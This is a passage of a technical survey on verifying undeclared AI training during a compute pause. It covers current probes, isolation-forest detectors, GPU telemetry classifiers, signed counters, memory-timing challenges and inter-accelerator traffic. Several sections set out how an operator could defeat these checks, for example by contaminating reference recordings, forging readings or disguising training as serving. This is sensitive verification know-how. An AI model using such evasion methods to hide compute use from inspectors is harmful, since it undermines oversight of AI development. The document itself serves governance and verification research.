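The detector is an isolation forest. It repeatedly splits the reference recordings by choosing a measurement at random and dividing the recordings at a random value of it. An unusual recording is soon alone in its group, while a typical one takes many splits to separate. The usual score is

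s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to separate the recording and c is the number to expect for a set of that size. The fewer the splits, the closer the score is to 1.

Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of a separate set of recordings of declared work scored above it. The detector then examined a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five windows.

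On a day kept for testing, Kimpson hid training inside declared serving in episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that were recorded in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the others triggered one after a median of three seconds. In separate tests of five ways to hide or disguise training, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows. Those tests did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, and none of the five methods adapted to the detector.

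The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm occurred during that idle time. The rest was less than half an hour (0.475 hours) of decode, with no alarms. When an event hasn't happened in t hours, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/t per hour, so the false alarm rate during decode could be as high as about 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

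The scores of declared and undeclared work were also close together. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. The overlap came only from the first window of each decode recording. A threshold of 0.629 separated the two groups well, but a modest change in how the chip served its model might cause errors.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, while a classifier that Kimpson trained on the same chip correctly ignored them. The signature check also flagged a training run that discarded all its updates.

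The operator must therefore declare everything it runs. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the detector flagged every prefill window. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often would need many recordings, and neither study tested how well the check works with a long list. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic, because a few popular models probably account for most serving. They also expect the signature to depend little on the content of the prompts, so inspectors could record a model answering questions about sport without seeing its sensitive work.

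### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends on two sets of reference recordings made on the operator's chips. The detector learns what declared work looks like from the fitting recordings, and the threshold recordings determine how unusual a window must be before the detector flags it. Kimpson spoiled each set in turn and found that the check could fail obviously or without any visible sign.

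A loud failure produces constant alarms on honest work. When both parts contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The monitor was useless in that state, but the verifier would have noticed at once and could have recorded the missing work.

In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on honest work. This happened when idling was missing from the fitting recordings but present in the threshold recordings. Idle windows therefore scored high and pushed the threshold up from 0.629 to 0.786. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. An inspector could cause this by accident by recording the two parts on different days with different lists of workloads.

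| Fault in the reference | Alarms on declared work | Hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| Idling and prefill missing from both parts | Almost constant when idle | Flagged |
| Prefill missing from both parts, idling only from the fitting recordings | None | All 188 episodes missed |
| Training makes up about 5% of the threshold recordings | Fewer than before | The hidden run most like serving is missed |
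| Training makes up 7% of the fitting recordings | Fewer than before | Full fine-tuning is missed |

An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the inspectors record declared work. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5% of them, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to 28 minutes of declared work made the detector miss every window of the hidden run that most resembled serving.

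If the recordings used to fit the detector include training, the detector learns to treat training as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the detector missed every window of a separate run that fine-tuned the whole model, but it still flagged every window of a lighter kind of fine-tuning. Training had to make up 60% of the recordings before the detector missed every window of the hidden run most like serving.

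Kimpson suggests checking the monitor with a positive control, a workload the verifier knows is training. A working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the monitor with its threshold raised to 0.786 flagged 0.17%, so a single control would have exposed the raised threshold.

Passing the test is weaker evidence. With 90 seconds of training among the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run completely. Ordinary training differs so much from serving that it scores above even a threshold that is too high. A control can expose this fault only if it resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. A verifier should use several controls, including some in which training takes up only part of the chip's time. Inspectors must also watch these controls, since an operator that controls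 the software could make a control easier to detect than its own hidden run.

Better still, inspectors can make sure that the reference is clean. To do that, they have to know that the code they reviewed is the code running on the chip, which Scher and Thiergart think may be difficult. Kimpson compares this to a known problem in verifying nuclear warheads. Inspectors can compare a warhead with a template, but somebody first has to show that the template is a real warhead.

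The inspectors should also record the reference on several days. With a short reference from a single decode run, the detector flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of the remaining windows from that run. With a reference that covered several sessions, it flagged five of 850 decode windows over five days, though some of those windows were part of the reference.

### How many chips to measure

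Fitting a probe to every accelerator in a large cluster would be a major project. If training occupies a reasonable share of the chips, a random sample is enough. *Verifiable Random Sampling* gives the general formula, so take *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) and apply its items to chips. When k of a cluster's n chips are training and the verifier measures m chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is training is

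P = 1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss the training altogether.

For a large cluster, this is very close to 1 − (1 − q)^m, where q = k/n is the share of chips that are training. A probe may also fail to detect training on the chip it measures. If it succeeds with probability d, and the probes succeed or fail independently, then

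P ≈ 1 − (1 − qd)^m

and the number of probes needed is

m ≥ ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − qd)

| Share of chips training | Probes for a 95% chance, if each always detects training | Probes for a 99% chance, if each always detects training | Probes for a 95% chance, if each detects training half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 598 |
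| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5,990 |

The number of probes a verifier needs barely depends on the size of the cluster. Catching training on 5% of the chips takes about 59 probes, whether the cluster has 10,000 chips or a million. But sampling works badly against very small jobs. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 59 probes would have less than a 0.5% chance of landing on any chip in a particular eight-chip server.

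A verifier concerned with the largest runs can accept that weakness. The imaginary cluster that needs 29 days for 10²⁶ operations would need more than a year and a half with 5% of its chips, and about eight years with 1%. Around 60 to 120 probes would therefore be enough for the shares of the cluster that matter most during a pause. Each probe should be in a different server, because the chips in one server usually work on the same job and a second probe there would add little.

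Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses the same reasoning for a different inspection, in which each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights in its memory. For a run that lasts one inspection period of T days, the number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − [H ÷ (aTC)] × [1 − e^(−fT)])

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is the period in days, and C is the number of chips the operator owns. H ÷ (aTC) is therefore the share of chips the run needs. The last bracket plays the same role as d. It is the chance that an inspected chip saved at least one record, if it saves an average of f records a day. With one record every ten days and a period of 30 days, that chance is about 95%.

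Shavit estimates that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations in a world with ten million advanced chips would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Saved records have an advantage over probes because an inspector can choose which chips to check afterwards, when the operator can no longer change which ones it used. A probe measures only what happens while it is in place. If the operator knows where the probes are, it can schedule training on the other chips, and the formula fails. To hide their locations, the verifier could put identical sealed boxes on every server and fit probes in only some of them. It could also fit probes everywhere and analyse a random selection of recordings, though that gives up much of the saving.

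More probes also mean more false alarms. If each probe raised one every 8.8 hours, 59 probes would raise about 160 a day. An alarm's duration should help inspectors tell whether it is false. In Kimpson's test, false alarms on the idle chip took up at most about 0.1% of the time, whereas a chip that trained all day would be in alarm almost continuously. If 5% of the chips were training, about three of the 59 probes would be in this state. An undeclared update to a served model could also cause long alarms, so the operator should announce each update in advance and let inspectors add it to the reference.

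### Other chips and larger jobs

Neither study tested a second chip. Gargiulo and Kulp take some encouragement from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), whose classifier worked across nine types of GPU, though it used the chips' own telemetry. But a classifier can fail to transfer even between chips of the same type. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on the new recordings.

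| Detector | Detection of the hidden run most like serving | Decode wrongly flagged | Prefill wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier taught on the monitored chip | 100% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Rebuilt classifier, taught no disguises | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Rebuilt classifier, taught disguises | 100% | 0% | 100% |

One rebuilt classifier missed the hidden run entirely, while the other classified all prefill as training. The comparison is a little unfair to the rebuilt classifiers. They reached only 91% accuracy on their original recordings, compared with the 97% Gargiulo and Kulp had reported, and the two studies filtered the current differently. The top two detectors were also trained on the same prefill recordings used to calculate their prefill figures. Still, a verifier could not have predicted which mistake to expect. The results support recording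 on the operator's own chips, whichever approach the verifier chooses.

Fitting the probe may be harder in a large cluster than on the test bench. Servers with eight GPUs often mount them on a shared circuit board that supplies their power, so there may be no separate cable to clamp. The verifier would then need a sensor built into the board, or a probe on a supply that feeds several GPUs, a setup Kimpson did not test. Even on the H200 card, the probe missed the current the GPU drew through its motherboard slot.

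Large jobs also change the signal. In both studies, one chip held the whole model and updated every weight. When a job divides the weights among many chips, each chip updates only its own part, so the dip could be much shorter. The chips also exchange gradients, which should add a second quiet period to each iteration and might make training easier to recognise. But chips serving a large model together also pause to communicate. Only measurements on a real multi-chip job can show which effect matters more.

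The evidence also doesn't settle the effect of power smoothing. A filler program that runs whenever training pauses could hide the dip in power, or it could leave fluctuations that a fast probe can still distinguish from training. A signature check would at least flag the filler if the operator hadn't declared it. If the operator also ran the filler during declared serving, the inspectors would have to include it in the reference, and training and serving might then look more alike.

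Access may be the main obstacle. Kimpson and colleagues expect that verifiers will rarely be allowed to measure individual GPUs, so they worked on meters for racks and whole sites. An operator might fear that a foreign device inside its servers could spy on it or sabotage them. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides examine. The operator would scan each device and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection, and the verifier would put them in tamper-evident enclosures and regularly inspect some of the enclosures. Scher and Thiergart think producing enough monitoring equipment could take months to years, although it probably requires no major invention.

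## Reading the accelerators' own counters

An NVIDIA accelerator continually measures its own power, temperature, memory use and activity. Software on the server can read these counters without new hardware, so a verifier could in principle monitor every chip in a cluster. Probes that measure electrical current would probably cover only a sample. The weakness of the counters is that the operator may control the software that passes on the readings.

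### What the counters measure

Two pieces of NVIDIA software report the counters. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) supplies the basic readings, which engineers usually see through the command-line program nvidia-smi. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds more detailed readings for monitoring whole clusters.

The counters' definitions use a few GPU terms. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. The chip divides a kernel's work among identical units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An A100 has 108 of them. Each SM runs threads in groups called warps and has circuits called tensor cores that multiply matrices.

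| Software | Counter | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| NVML | GPU utilisation | Share of the sample period in which at least one kernel was running |
| NVML | Memory utilisation | Share of the sample period in which the chip was reading or writing its main memory |
| NVML | Memory used | How much of that memory is occupied |
| NVML | Power draw | Watts |
| NVML | Temperature | Degrees Celsius |
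| NVML | SM clock and memory clock (two counters) | How fast each part of the chip is running |
| NVML | PCIe traffic, sent and received (two counters) | Data passing between the accelerator and the rest of the server |
| DCGM | SM activity | Share of time in which an SM held at least one warp, averaged over all SMs |
| DCGM | Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active |
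| DCGM | FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity (three counters) | The same for the ordinary arithmetic units, by number format |
| DCGM | Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from main memory |
| DCGM | NVLink traffic, sent and received (two counters) | Data passing over the direct links between accelerators |

The memory-used counter is better than a power meter for telling an empty chip from one with a paused job loaded, because the paused job may occupy tens of gigabytes.

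Collecting the counters takes few computing resources. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, read DCGM's counters ten times a second on 319 GPUs at a university. On a server with four GPUs, this used about 0.9% of one processor core and produced 1.5 GB of data a day. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 37.5 TB a day, or a tenth of that at one reading a second.

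A zero or blank reading doesn't prove that a chip is idle. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for DCGM's detailed counters, explains that some chips can't measure all the counters at once, so the software switches between groups. If it takes readings too often, it returns zeros for counters it hasn't had time to measure. An administrator can also pause collection for a whole server, which engineers have to do before using certain debugging tools, and the readings are then blank.

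### Why a stalled job can look fully busy

GPU utilisation is the best-known of these figures and the easiest to misread. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time during which any kernel was running, however little of the chip that kernel used. Sheinberg and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that only loops. It can occupy one of an A100's 108 SMs and still produce a 100% reading. SM activity for the same program would be 1/108, or about 0.9%.

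A kernel also counts as running while it waits. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Samsung SDS that was training a model of 32.76 billion weights on 16 GPUs. After about five hours, at step 3,850 of 3,857, the job stopped making progress. Nobody noticed for three hours because utilisation still read 100% on 15 of the GPUs.

The cause was a small difference in how much training data each GPU had. One GPU had 53 fewer blocks of text than the GPU with the most, so it finished about seven steps early and moved on to the exchange that comes before saving a checkpoint. The other 15 were still combining gradients, so each side waited for the other to join its operation. According to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, such a mismatch leaves the operation hanging indefinitely on the GPU. The kernel never ends, so NVML keeps counting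 it.

Power gave the stall away. Kim and colleagues list what each GPU drew in the different states of the job:

| Power per GPU | GPU utilisation | State of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 940–1,040 W | 100% on all | Computing normally |
| About 640 W | 100% on all | Exchanging data |
| About 575 W | 55–100%, uneven | Short of training data |
| 190–195 W | 0% on one, 100% on the rest | Stalled or saving a checkpoint |
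| About 135 W | 0% on all | Idle |

A stall and a checkpoint look almost the same at first. During a checkpoint, however, the GPU reading 0% is always the one handling the save, and the job resumes within about two minutes.

An operator whose run has stopped could therefore seem to a verifier to be lying if utilisation were the only evidence. Sustained readings of 0% are more useful, because a chip that reads 0% hour after hour is very unlikely to be training, provided the reading is genuine. A single zero means little, because the sample period is only between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product.

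Low tensor activity should confirm a stall, because a kernel waiting for data multiplies no matrices. SM activity is less reliable here, since NVIDIA counts a waiting warp as active. A lack of traffic can also indicate a stall. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes software that starts looking for a faulty machine when tensor-core use is low or when no data has moved directly between the machines' memories for ten minutes. A chip with low power, almost no tensor activity and no traffic isn't contributing to a large training run. The verifier should also check the FP32 and FP16 counters, in case a job does its arithmetic outside the tensor cores.

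Utilisation still has some value as an average. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found a correlation of 0.78 between a job's mean utilisation and its mean power. But a verifier is interested in particular jobs, including unusual ones, and the utilisation figure for those can be badly wrong.

Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the built-in power sensors on the A100 and H100 measure only 25% of the running time. Power draw could be quite different during the other 75%. Averages over several minutes should be more reliable than single readings, unless the job's power use rises and falls in step with the sensor's sampling.

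### A classifier that uses nine counters

A few counters are enough to tell training from a stalled or idle job, but telling it from busy serving is harder because, as with power, no single level of activity is unique to training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. They tried 286 non-training configurations, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Prefill in 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly on this measure.

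They therefore built a classifier that also uses how the readings change over time. It samples NVML's nine counters once a second and splits the record into 30-second windows. From each window it computes 166 measurements, such as the average and spread of each counter, how regularly the power repeats, and whether memory use is growing. A random forest of 400 trees then classifies the window.

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were something else, such as physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining or an idle GPU. Nearly half the training runs were in disguise. When they tested the classifier on runs it hadn't seen, the results were:

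- accuracy: 98.2% of windows classified correctly
- detection rate: 98.9%
- false-alarm rate: 3.06%

The false-alarm rate is for one 30-second window of one GPU's readings. It isn't a rate per job or per day.

A verifier will sometimes encounter a chip model that it has never recorded. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model at a time out of the classifier's data and then tried the classifier on that model, using undisguised work. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% on the other, the B200 (the paper's text gives 99.4%, but a table gives 99.8%). Variety in the data seems to matter a lot. Classifiers built from a single data-centre model still scored above 90% on other data-centre models, but those built from a single consumer model often scored below 50%.

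These near-perfect scores are hard to reconcile with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. All the innocent work was undisguised, so a classifier that made no mistakes on undisguised work would raise no false alarms. Perhaps a classifier that has to recognise disguised training must draw its boundary closer to innocent work, and so misclassifies innocent work more often. The paper doesn't say whether this is the reason. A verifier has to expect disguises, so 3.06% is the safer figure to plan with.

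The classifier is less reliable against new disguises than against known ones. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads missing from its training data, but it detected all of them once examples were added. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret.

Training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even with disguises it hadn't seen before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to NVLink traffic, because the chips must keep exchanging data and an operator has to disguise that exchange as well as the computation. This explanation can't be quite right, because NVLink traffic is not among the nine counters. More likely, the classifier picked up side effects of the exchange, such as a change in power or PCIe traffic while the chips wait for each other. If so, adding DCGM's NVLink counters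 should improve detection further. That would help a verifier, since any run large enough to matter during a pause needs many chips.

Rahman and Tajdari also expect energy to become more important as disguises improve, because training does about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. However, an energy counter doesn't count tokens, and a chip running inference does about as much arithmetic as one that is training if it processes three times as many tokens. The argument works only if the verifier has a trustworthy token count.

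The largest gap in the evidence is that the tests included no inference service with many simultaneous users, which is what an operator that claims to be only serving would be running. The tests also covered only single servers with up to eight GPUs, all made by NVIDIA. Nobody yet knows the false-alarm rate on a large, live service.

### What 3.06% means for 100,000 chips

Suppose that a site with 100,000 accelerators is doing no training at all, and that the false-alarm rate there is the same as in the tests. At any moment, the classifier would wrongly flag

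100,000 × 0.0306 = 3,060 chips

A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so the average chip would trigger about 88 false alarms a day and the whole site about 8.8 million, too many for any inspectorate to investigate individually.

The verifier can reduce the number by judging whole jobs instead of single chips. How much this helps depends on whether the chips in a job tend to be misclassified together. If they always are, either all the chips in an eight-chip job are flagged or none are. With 12,500 such jobs, about 383 would be under suspicion at once. The operator would have to explain only those jobs, though they would still contain 3,060 chips.

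If the classifier's mistakes on different chips are independent, grouping works far better. Suppose that the verifier flags a job only when the classifier flags at least five of its eight chips. The chance of a false alarm for one job in one window is then

C(8,5) × 0.0306⁵ × 0.9694³ + … + 0.0306⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

Across 12,500 jobs, that averages 0.017 flagged jobs at any moment, or around 50 false alarms a day for the whole site.

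| Chips in each job | Jobs on the site | Innocent jobs flagged at once, if a job's chips are misclassified together | Innocent jobs flagged at once, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| 8 | 12,500 | About 383 | About 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 3 | Practically none |

Real sites are probably closer to the third column than the fourth, because the chips in a job run the same program at the same time. Separate copies of one served model may also be misclassified together, but a single explanation, checked once, could clear them all.

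Requiring a majority also makes disguised training easier to miss. If a disguise lets the classifier flag only 43% of the chips that are training, and its errors are independent, it would flag at least five of eight chips only 22% of the time. Requiring only three of eight would raise the detection rate to 74%, but about 18 innocent jobs would then be under suspicion at once. The verifier has to choose the rule based on the worst disguise it expects, not the average one.

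Grouping chips by job helps little at a site where most jobs are small. At the university that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, users requested a single GPU for 95% of jobs. A developer's cluster should have far more large jobs, but the verifier may have to rely on the operator to say which chips belong to which job. An operator could list one training run on 1,000 chips as 1,000 separate serving jobs. Grouping the chips by the traffic between them would be harder for the operator to cheat.

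### Whose software delivers the readings

Everything so far assumes that the readings are true. Whether a verifier can rely on that depends mainly on who runs the server's software.

If the operator rents its accelerators from a cloud host, the host can read the counters itself. In the case Rahman and Tajdari consider, the tenant controls its own programs but not the server's operating system, so it cannot alter what the host reads. NVIDIA's drivers also reserve DCGM's detailed counters for administrators. A host could therefore check a tenant's claim today with software it probably already runs. The host loses this advantage if the tenant rents bare machines and installs its own operating system, because the tenant is then the administrator.

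An operator that owns its cluster controls all the software between the chip and the verifier. It could replace the real readings with invented ones, or with readings it recorded earlier, when the cluster was not training.

An outside power meter would expose some of these lies. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug on a desktop computer. For ordinary work they found

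power at the wall ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W

with a typical error of 38 watts. Power at the wall thus followed the GPU's reading almost watt for watt, on top of a roughly constant amount for the rest of the computer. Some disguised runs also made the main processor work much harder, which raised the computer's other consumption from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. The GPU's counters didn't register this, but the plug did.

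The same comparison should work on a large site. Suppose an owner reports 100,000 B300s as idle while 5% of them are training. On Kim and colleagues' figures, each of those 5,000 chips draws at least 805 watts more than its forged reading, so the meter would show about 4 MW more than the owner reported. That difference is easy to detect because 100,000 idle chips would draw only 13.5 MW. An owner that claims to be serving inference can hide training more easily, because it can report the true amount of power and falsify only the pattern.

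### What signed readings would need

The usual remedy for forged data is a digital signature. The chip would sign each set of readings with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the readings came from that chip and that nobody had changed them on the way.

The key alone isn't enough. Rahman and Tajdari list what the hardware would have to guarantee:

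- The software that signs a reading must get it straight from the chip, by a route that the server's owner can't interfere with. Otherwise the chip would put a valid signature on a false number.
- Each signed message must include a fresh random number from the verifier. Without one, the owner could send last week's genuine readings again.
- The chip must check the monitoring program when it starts, so that the owner can't swap it for one that labels everything as inference.

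The verifier would also need a complete list of the chips, by serial number, and would have to treat any chip that sends no readings as suspicious, because signed readings from 95,000 accelerators don't show what the other 5,000 are doing.

According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026), commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor their use. Even the H100 can't keep a sealed log, and a server administrator can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

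The nearest existing feature is NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's owner and lets the customer check that the chip is genuine. According to Monfared and colleagues, it offers some protection for readings but doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how the chip is used. They add that other researchers have broken it at low cost, and that NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. That exclusion matters more here than for an ordinary cloud customer, because an operator that owns its cluster has unlimited physical access to the chips.

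### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues take a different approach, which needs no honest counter. The verifier sends the accelerator a puzzle, then checks both the answer and how long it took. A chip that is busy with something else answers late. They built four such tests:

| Test | What the chip has to do | What slows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try random inputs until one gives a result below a set target | Other use of the arithmetic units and memory |
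| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices | Other use of the tensor cores |
| Repeated squaring | Square a large number over and over, where each step needs the result of the one before | Other use of the ordinary arithmetic units |
| Memory test | Compute a result from a large block of random data stored in the chip's memory | Moving that data out of the chip's memory |

The hash search depends on luck, so its timing varies widely. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p tries on average, and the solving time follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. After n puzzles, the average time is uncertain by about 1/√n of its value, so detecting a 10% slowdown at two standard deviations takes around 400 puzzles. Repeated squaring has much steadier timing and should need far fewer puzzles.

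The memory test is the most promising for checking a pause. The verifier first fills most of the chip's memory with random data, which can't be compressed. Later, at a moment that the operator can't predict, it sends a random number, and the chip has to combine that number with the stored data and return the result. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the chip must fetch it over the slower PCIe link. The extra delay is roughly

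ΔT ≈ S ÷ B

where S is the amount of data it has to fetch and B is the speed of the link. On an H100 with a 60 GB block, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, and the two cases were easy to tell apart. They remained so when the challenge came over a network.

This test draws almost no extra power and barely slows other work, while the three puzzles that run continuously use noticeable power and slow serving. But its stored data take up memory that a serving operator needs for its models and cache. The test therefore suits an operator that claims to be idle, since it doesn't need that memory if the claim is true.

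Filling the memory makes training harder but doesn't rule it out. On an H100 with 80 GB, a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB free. Kim and colleagues needed 16 bytes for every weight they trained, or about 525 GB for their model. With 20 GB free on each chip, holding this would take at least 27 chips instead of seven, before counting intermediate results. An operator with a large idle cluster has plenty of chips, so the verifier should fill as much of the memory as it can.

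The operator could also use one chip to answer a challenge meant for another. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that did the work, but their method can't distinguish one H100 from another. If the verifier challenged 1,000 chips in turn, the operator might be able to answer every challenge with a few chips that were being used as declared. Challenging every declared chip at the same moment would mostly prevent this, although an operator with undeclared chips could still use those to answer.

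Monfared and colleagues haven't measured how often any of the tests is wrong. The competing work in their experiments was inference, never training. A late answer shows only that a chip was busy, so the tests could help refute a claim that a cluster is idle, but they can't show that a busy cluster is training.

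## Watching the traffic between accelerators

Accelerators that train one large model together have to exchange data, even if the operator smooths their power draw or forges their counters. The data travel over cables and through switches, where a verifier could measure how much is sent and when, without reading it. This method detects ordinary training well, but it works less well where serving also moves a lot of data, and badly for training methods designed to communicate rarely.

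### Why gradients travel in bursts

The all-reduce that averages gradients is an example of collective communication, an operation that no participant can finish unless all the others take part. A common version is the ring all-reduce. Suppose that N copies of a model each hold M bytes of gradients, and that each copy divides them into N equal pieces. In every round, each copy sends one piece to the next copy in the ring, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each copy holds the complete sum for one piece. The copies then pass the finished pieces round the ring, which takes another N − 1 rounds. Each copy therefore sends

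2 × (N − 1) × M/N bytes

and receives the same amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula too. With many copies it comes to almost 2M, so adding copies hardly changes what each one sends.

The copies work in step, so they also start sending data together. *Generative AI in Data Center Networking* (2024) describes network cards that quickly reach full capacity and stay there for seconds to tens of seconds, while ordinary cloud traffic averages below 20% of capacity and changes from hour to hour. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), which profiles the training of a small GPT model on an ideal network, finds the traffic regular enough to predict in fine detail, whereas ordinary cloud traffic is predictable only in broad outline.

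Copies of a served model have nothing to average, so the traffic between them can be close to zero.

### Links inside a rack and the network between racks

Two kinds of connection carry this traffic. Direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink join the accelerators within a server or, in some newer designs, a whole rack. A separate network of cables and switches, usually InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet, joins the servers and racks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists a current InfiniBand connection at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and lists twice that for some H100 clusters.

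Chips that share the work of a layer exchange the most data, so engineers normally put them in the same machine, where direct links connect them. The network between machines mostly carries gradients and the results that one group of layers passes to the next.

Baker and colleagues think that tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult. They think a verifier could tap a network card or switch instead, but would get a less complete picture of the traffic. The NVLink counters on the chips cover some of that gap, but only if the verifier can trust them.

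### Gradients and text compared

Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 H100s, each holding one copy, and an iteration took about 6.2 seconds. With two bytes for each gradient, one copy's gradients come to

405 × 10⁹ × 2 = 810 GB

If each group sends its gradients to a central server and gets the average back, the traffic in each direction is 810 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 131 GB/s. A ring would double this.

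Now suppose that the same 128 chips serve the model. Meta reported a prefill speed of about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which scales up to 40,000 on 128. The model knows 128,000 different tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and the incoming text amounts to

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

During one 6.2-second iteration, the group would exchange 810 GB of gradients in each direction when training, but take in only about half a megabyte of text when serving, a ratio of roughly 1.5 million to one. The serving figure is a crude scaling from 16 chips to 128, but even if serving were ten times as fast, the ratio would still be 150,000 to one. Generated text needs even less capacity than input text, because the 16 GPUs decoded only about 1,000 tokens per second.

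The exchange itself can be short. If each of the 128 chips has a 400 Gb/s connection, the group can send 6,400 GB/s, and the 1,620 GB of a ring all-reduce would take a quarter of a second. Real networks are slower. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports typical speeds of 100 to 180 Gb/s for gradient traffic on a working cluster, and at that speed the exchange would last 0.6 to 1 second. A meter that reports one average per minute would show each connection running at about 16 Gb/s, or 4% of its capacity, so a verifier who looked only at such averages might conclude that the network was nearly idle.

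### When serving moves as much data as training

The comparison with text assumes that only prompts and answers leave the machines, which isn't true where prefill machines send the KV cache to separate decode machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measures how fast this produces data. The rate for one copy of a model is

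cache rate = size of the cache for a prompt ÷ time to process the prompt

On a server with eight H200s, the open model MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gb/s (7.5 GB/s) of cache from prompts of 32,000 tokens. Sixteen such servers, or 128 chips, would send about 120 GB/s, almost as much as the 131 GB/s of gradients in Scher and Thiergart's example.

Newer models often need much less bandwidth. Many have hybrid attention, in which only a few layers keep a cache that grows with the text. One of these, MiMo-V2-Flash, produced 4.66 Gb/s from prompts of the same length. Prompt length also matters, and MiniMax-M2.5 produced only about 5 Gb/s from 1,000-token prompts. The verifier therefore can't infer much from the total volume without knowing which model the operator serves and how long the prompts are.

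A model may also be too large for one machine. Llama 3.1 405B, with its weights in 16-bit numbers, doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s. If the operator puts half the layers on a second server, the first has to pass on intermediate results for every token. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give their size as

S = B × T × d × s

where B is the number of sequences, T the number of tokens in each, d the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and s the bytes per number. For this model d is 16,384 and s is 2, so each token adds 32,768 bytes. At 40,000 tokens per second, that makes 1.3 GB/s for the 128 chips.

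| What 128 accelerators are doing | Average traffic between machines | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 131 GB/s each way, or 262 with a ring | Bursts every 6.2 seconds, all chips together |
| Prefill for MiniMax-M2.5, long prompts | 120 GB/s outwards | A transfer for each request |
| Prefill for MiMo-V2-Flash, long prompts | 9 GB/s outwards | A transfer for each request |
| Prefill for Llama 3.1 405B, each copy on two servers | 1.3 GB/s | Small transfers within each pair of servers |
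| Taking in prompts only | 85 KB/s inwards | Irregular |

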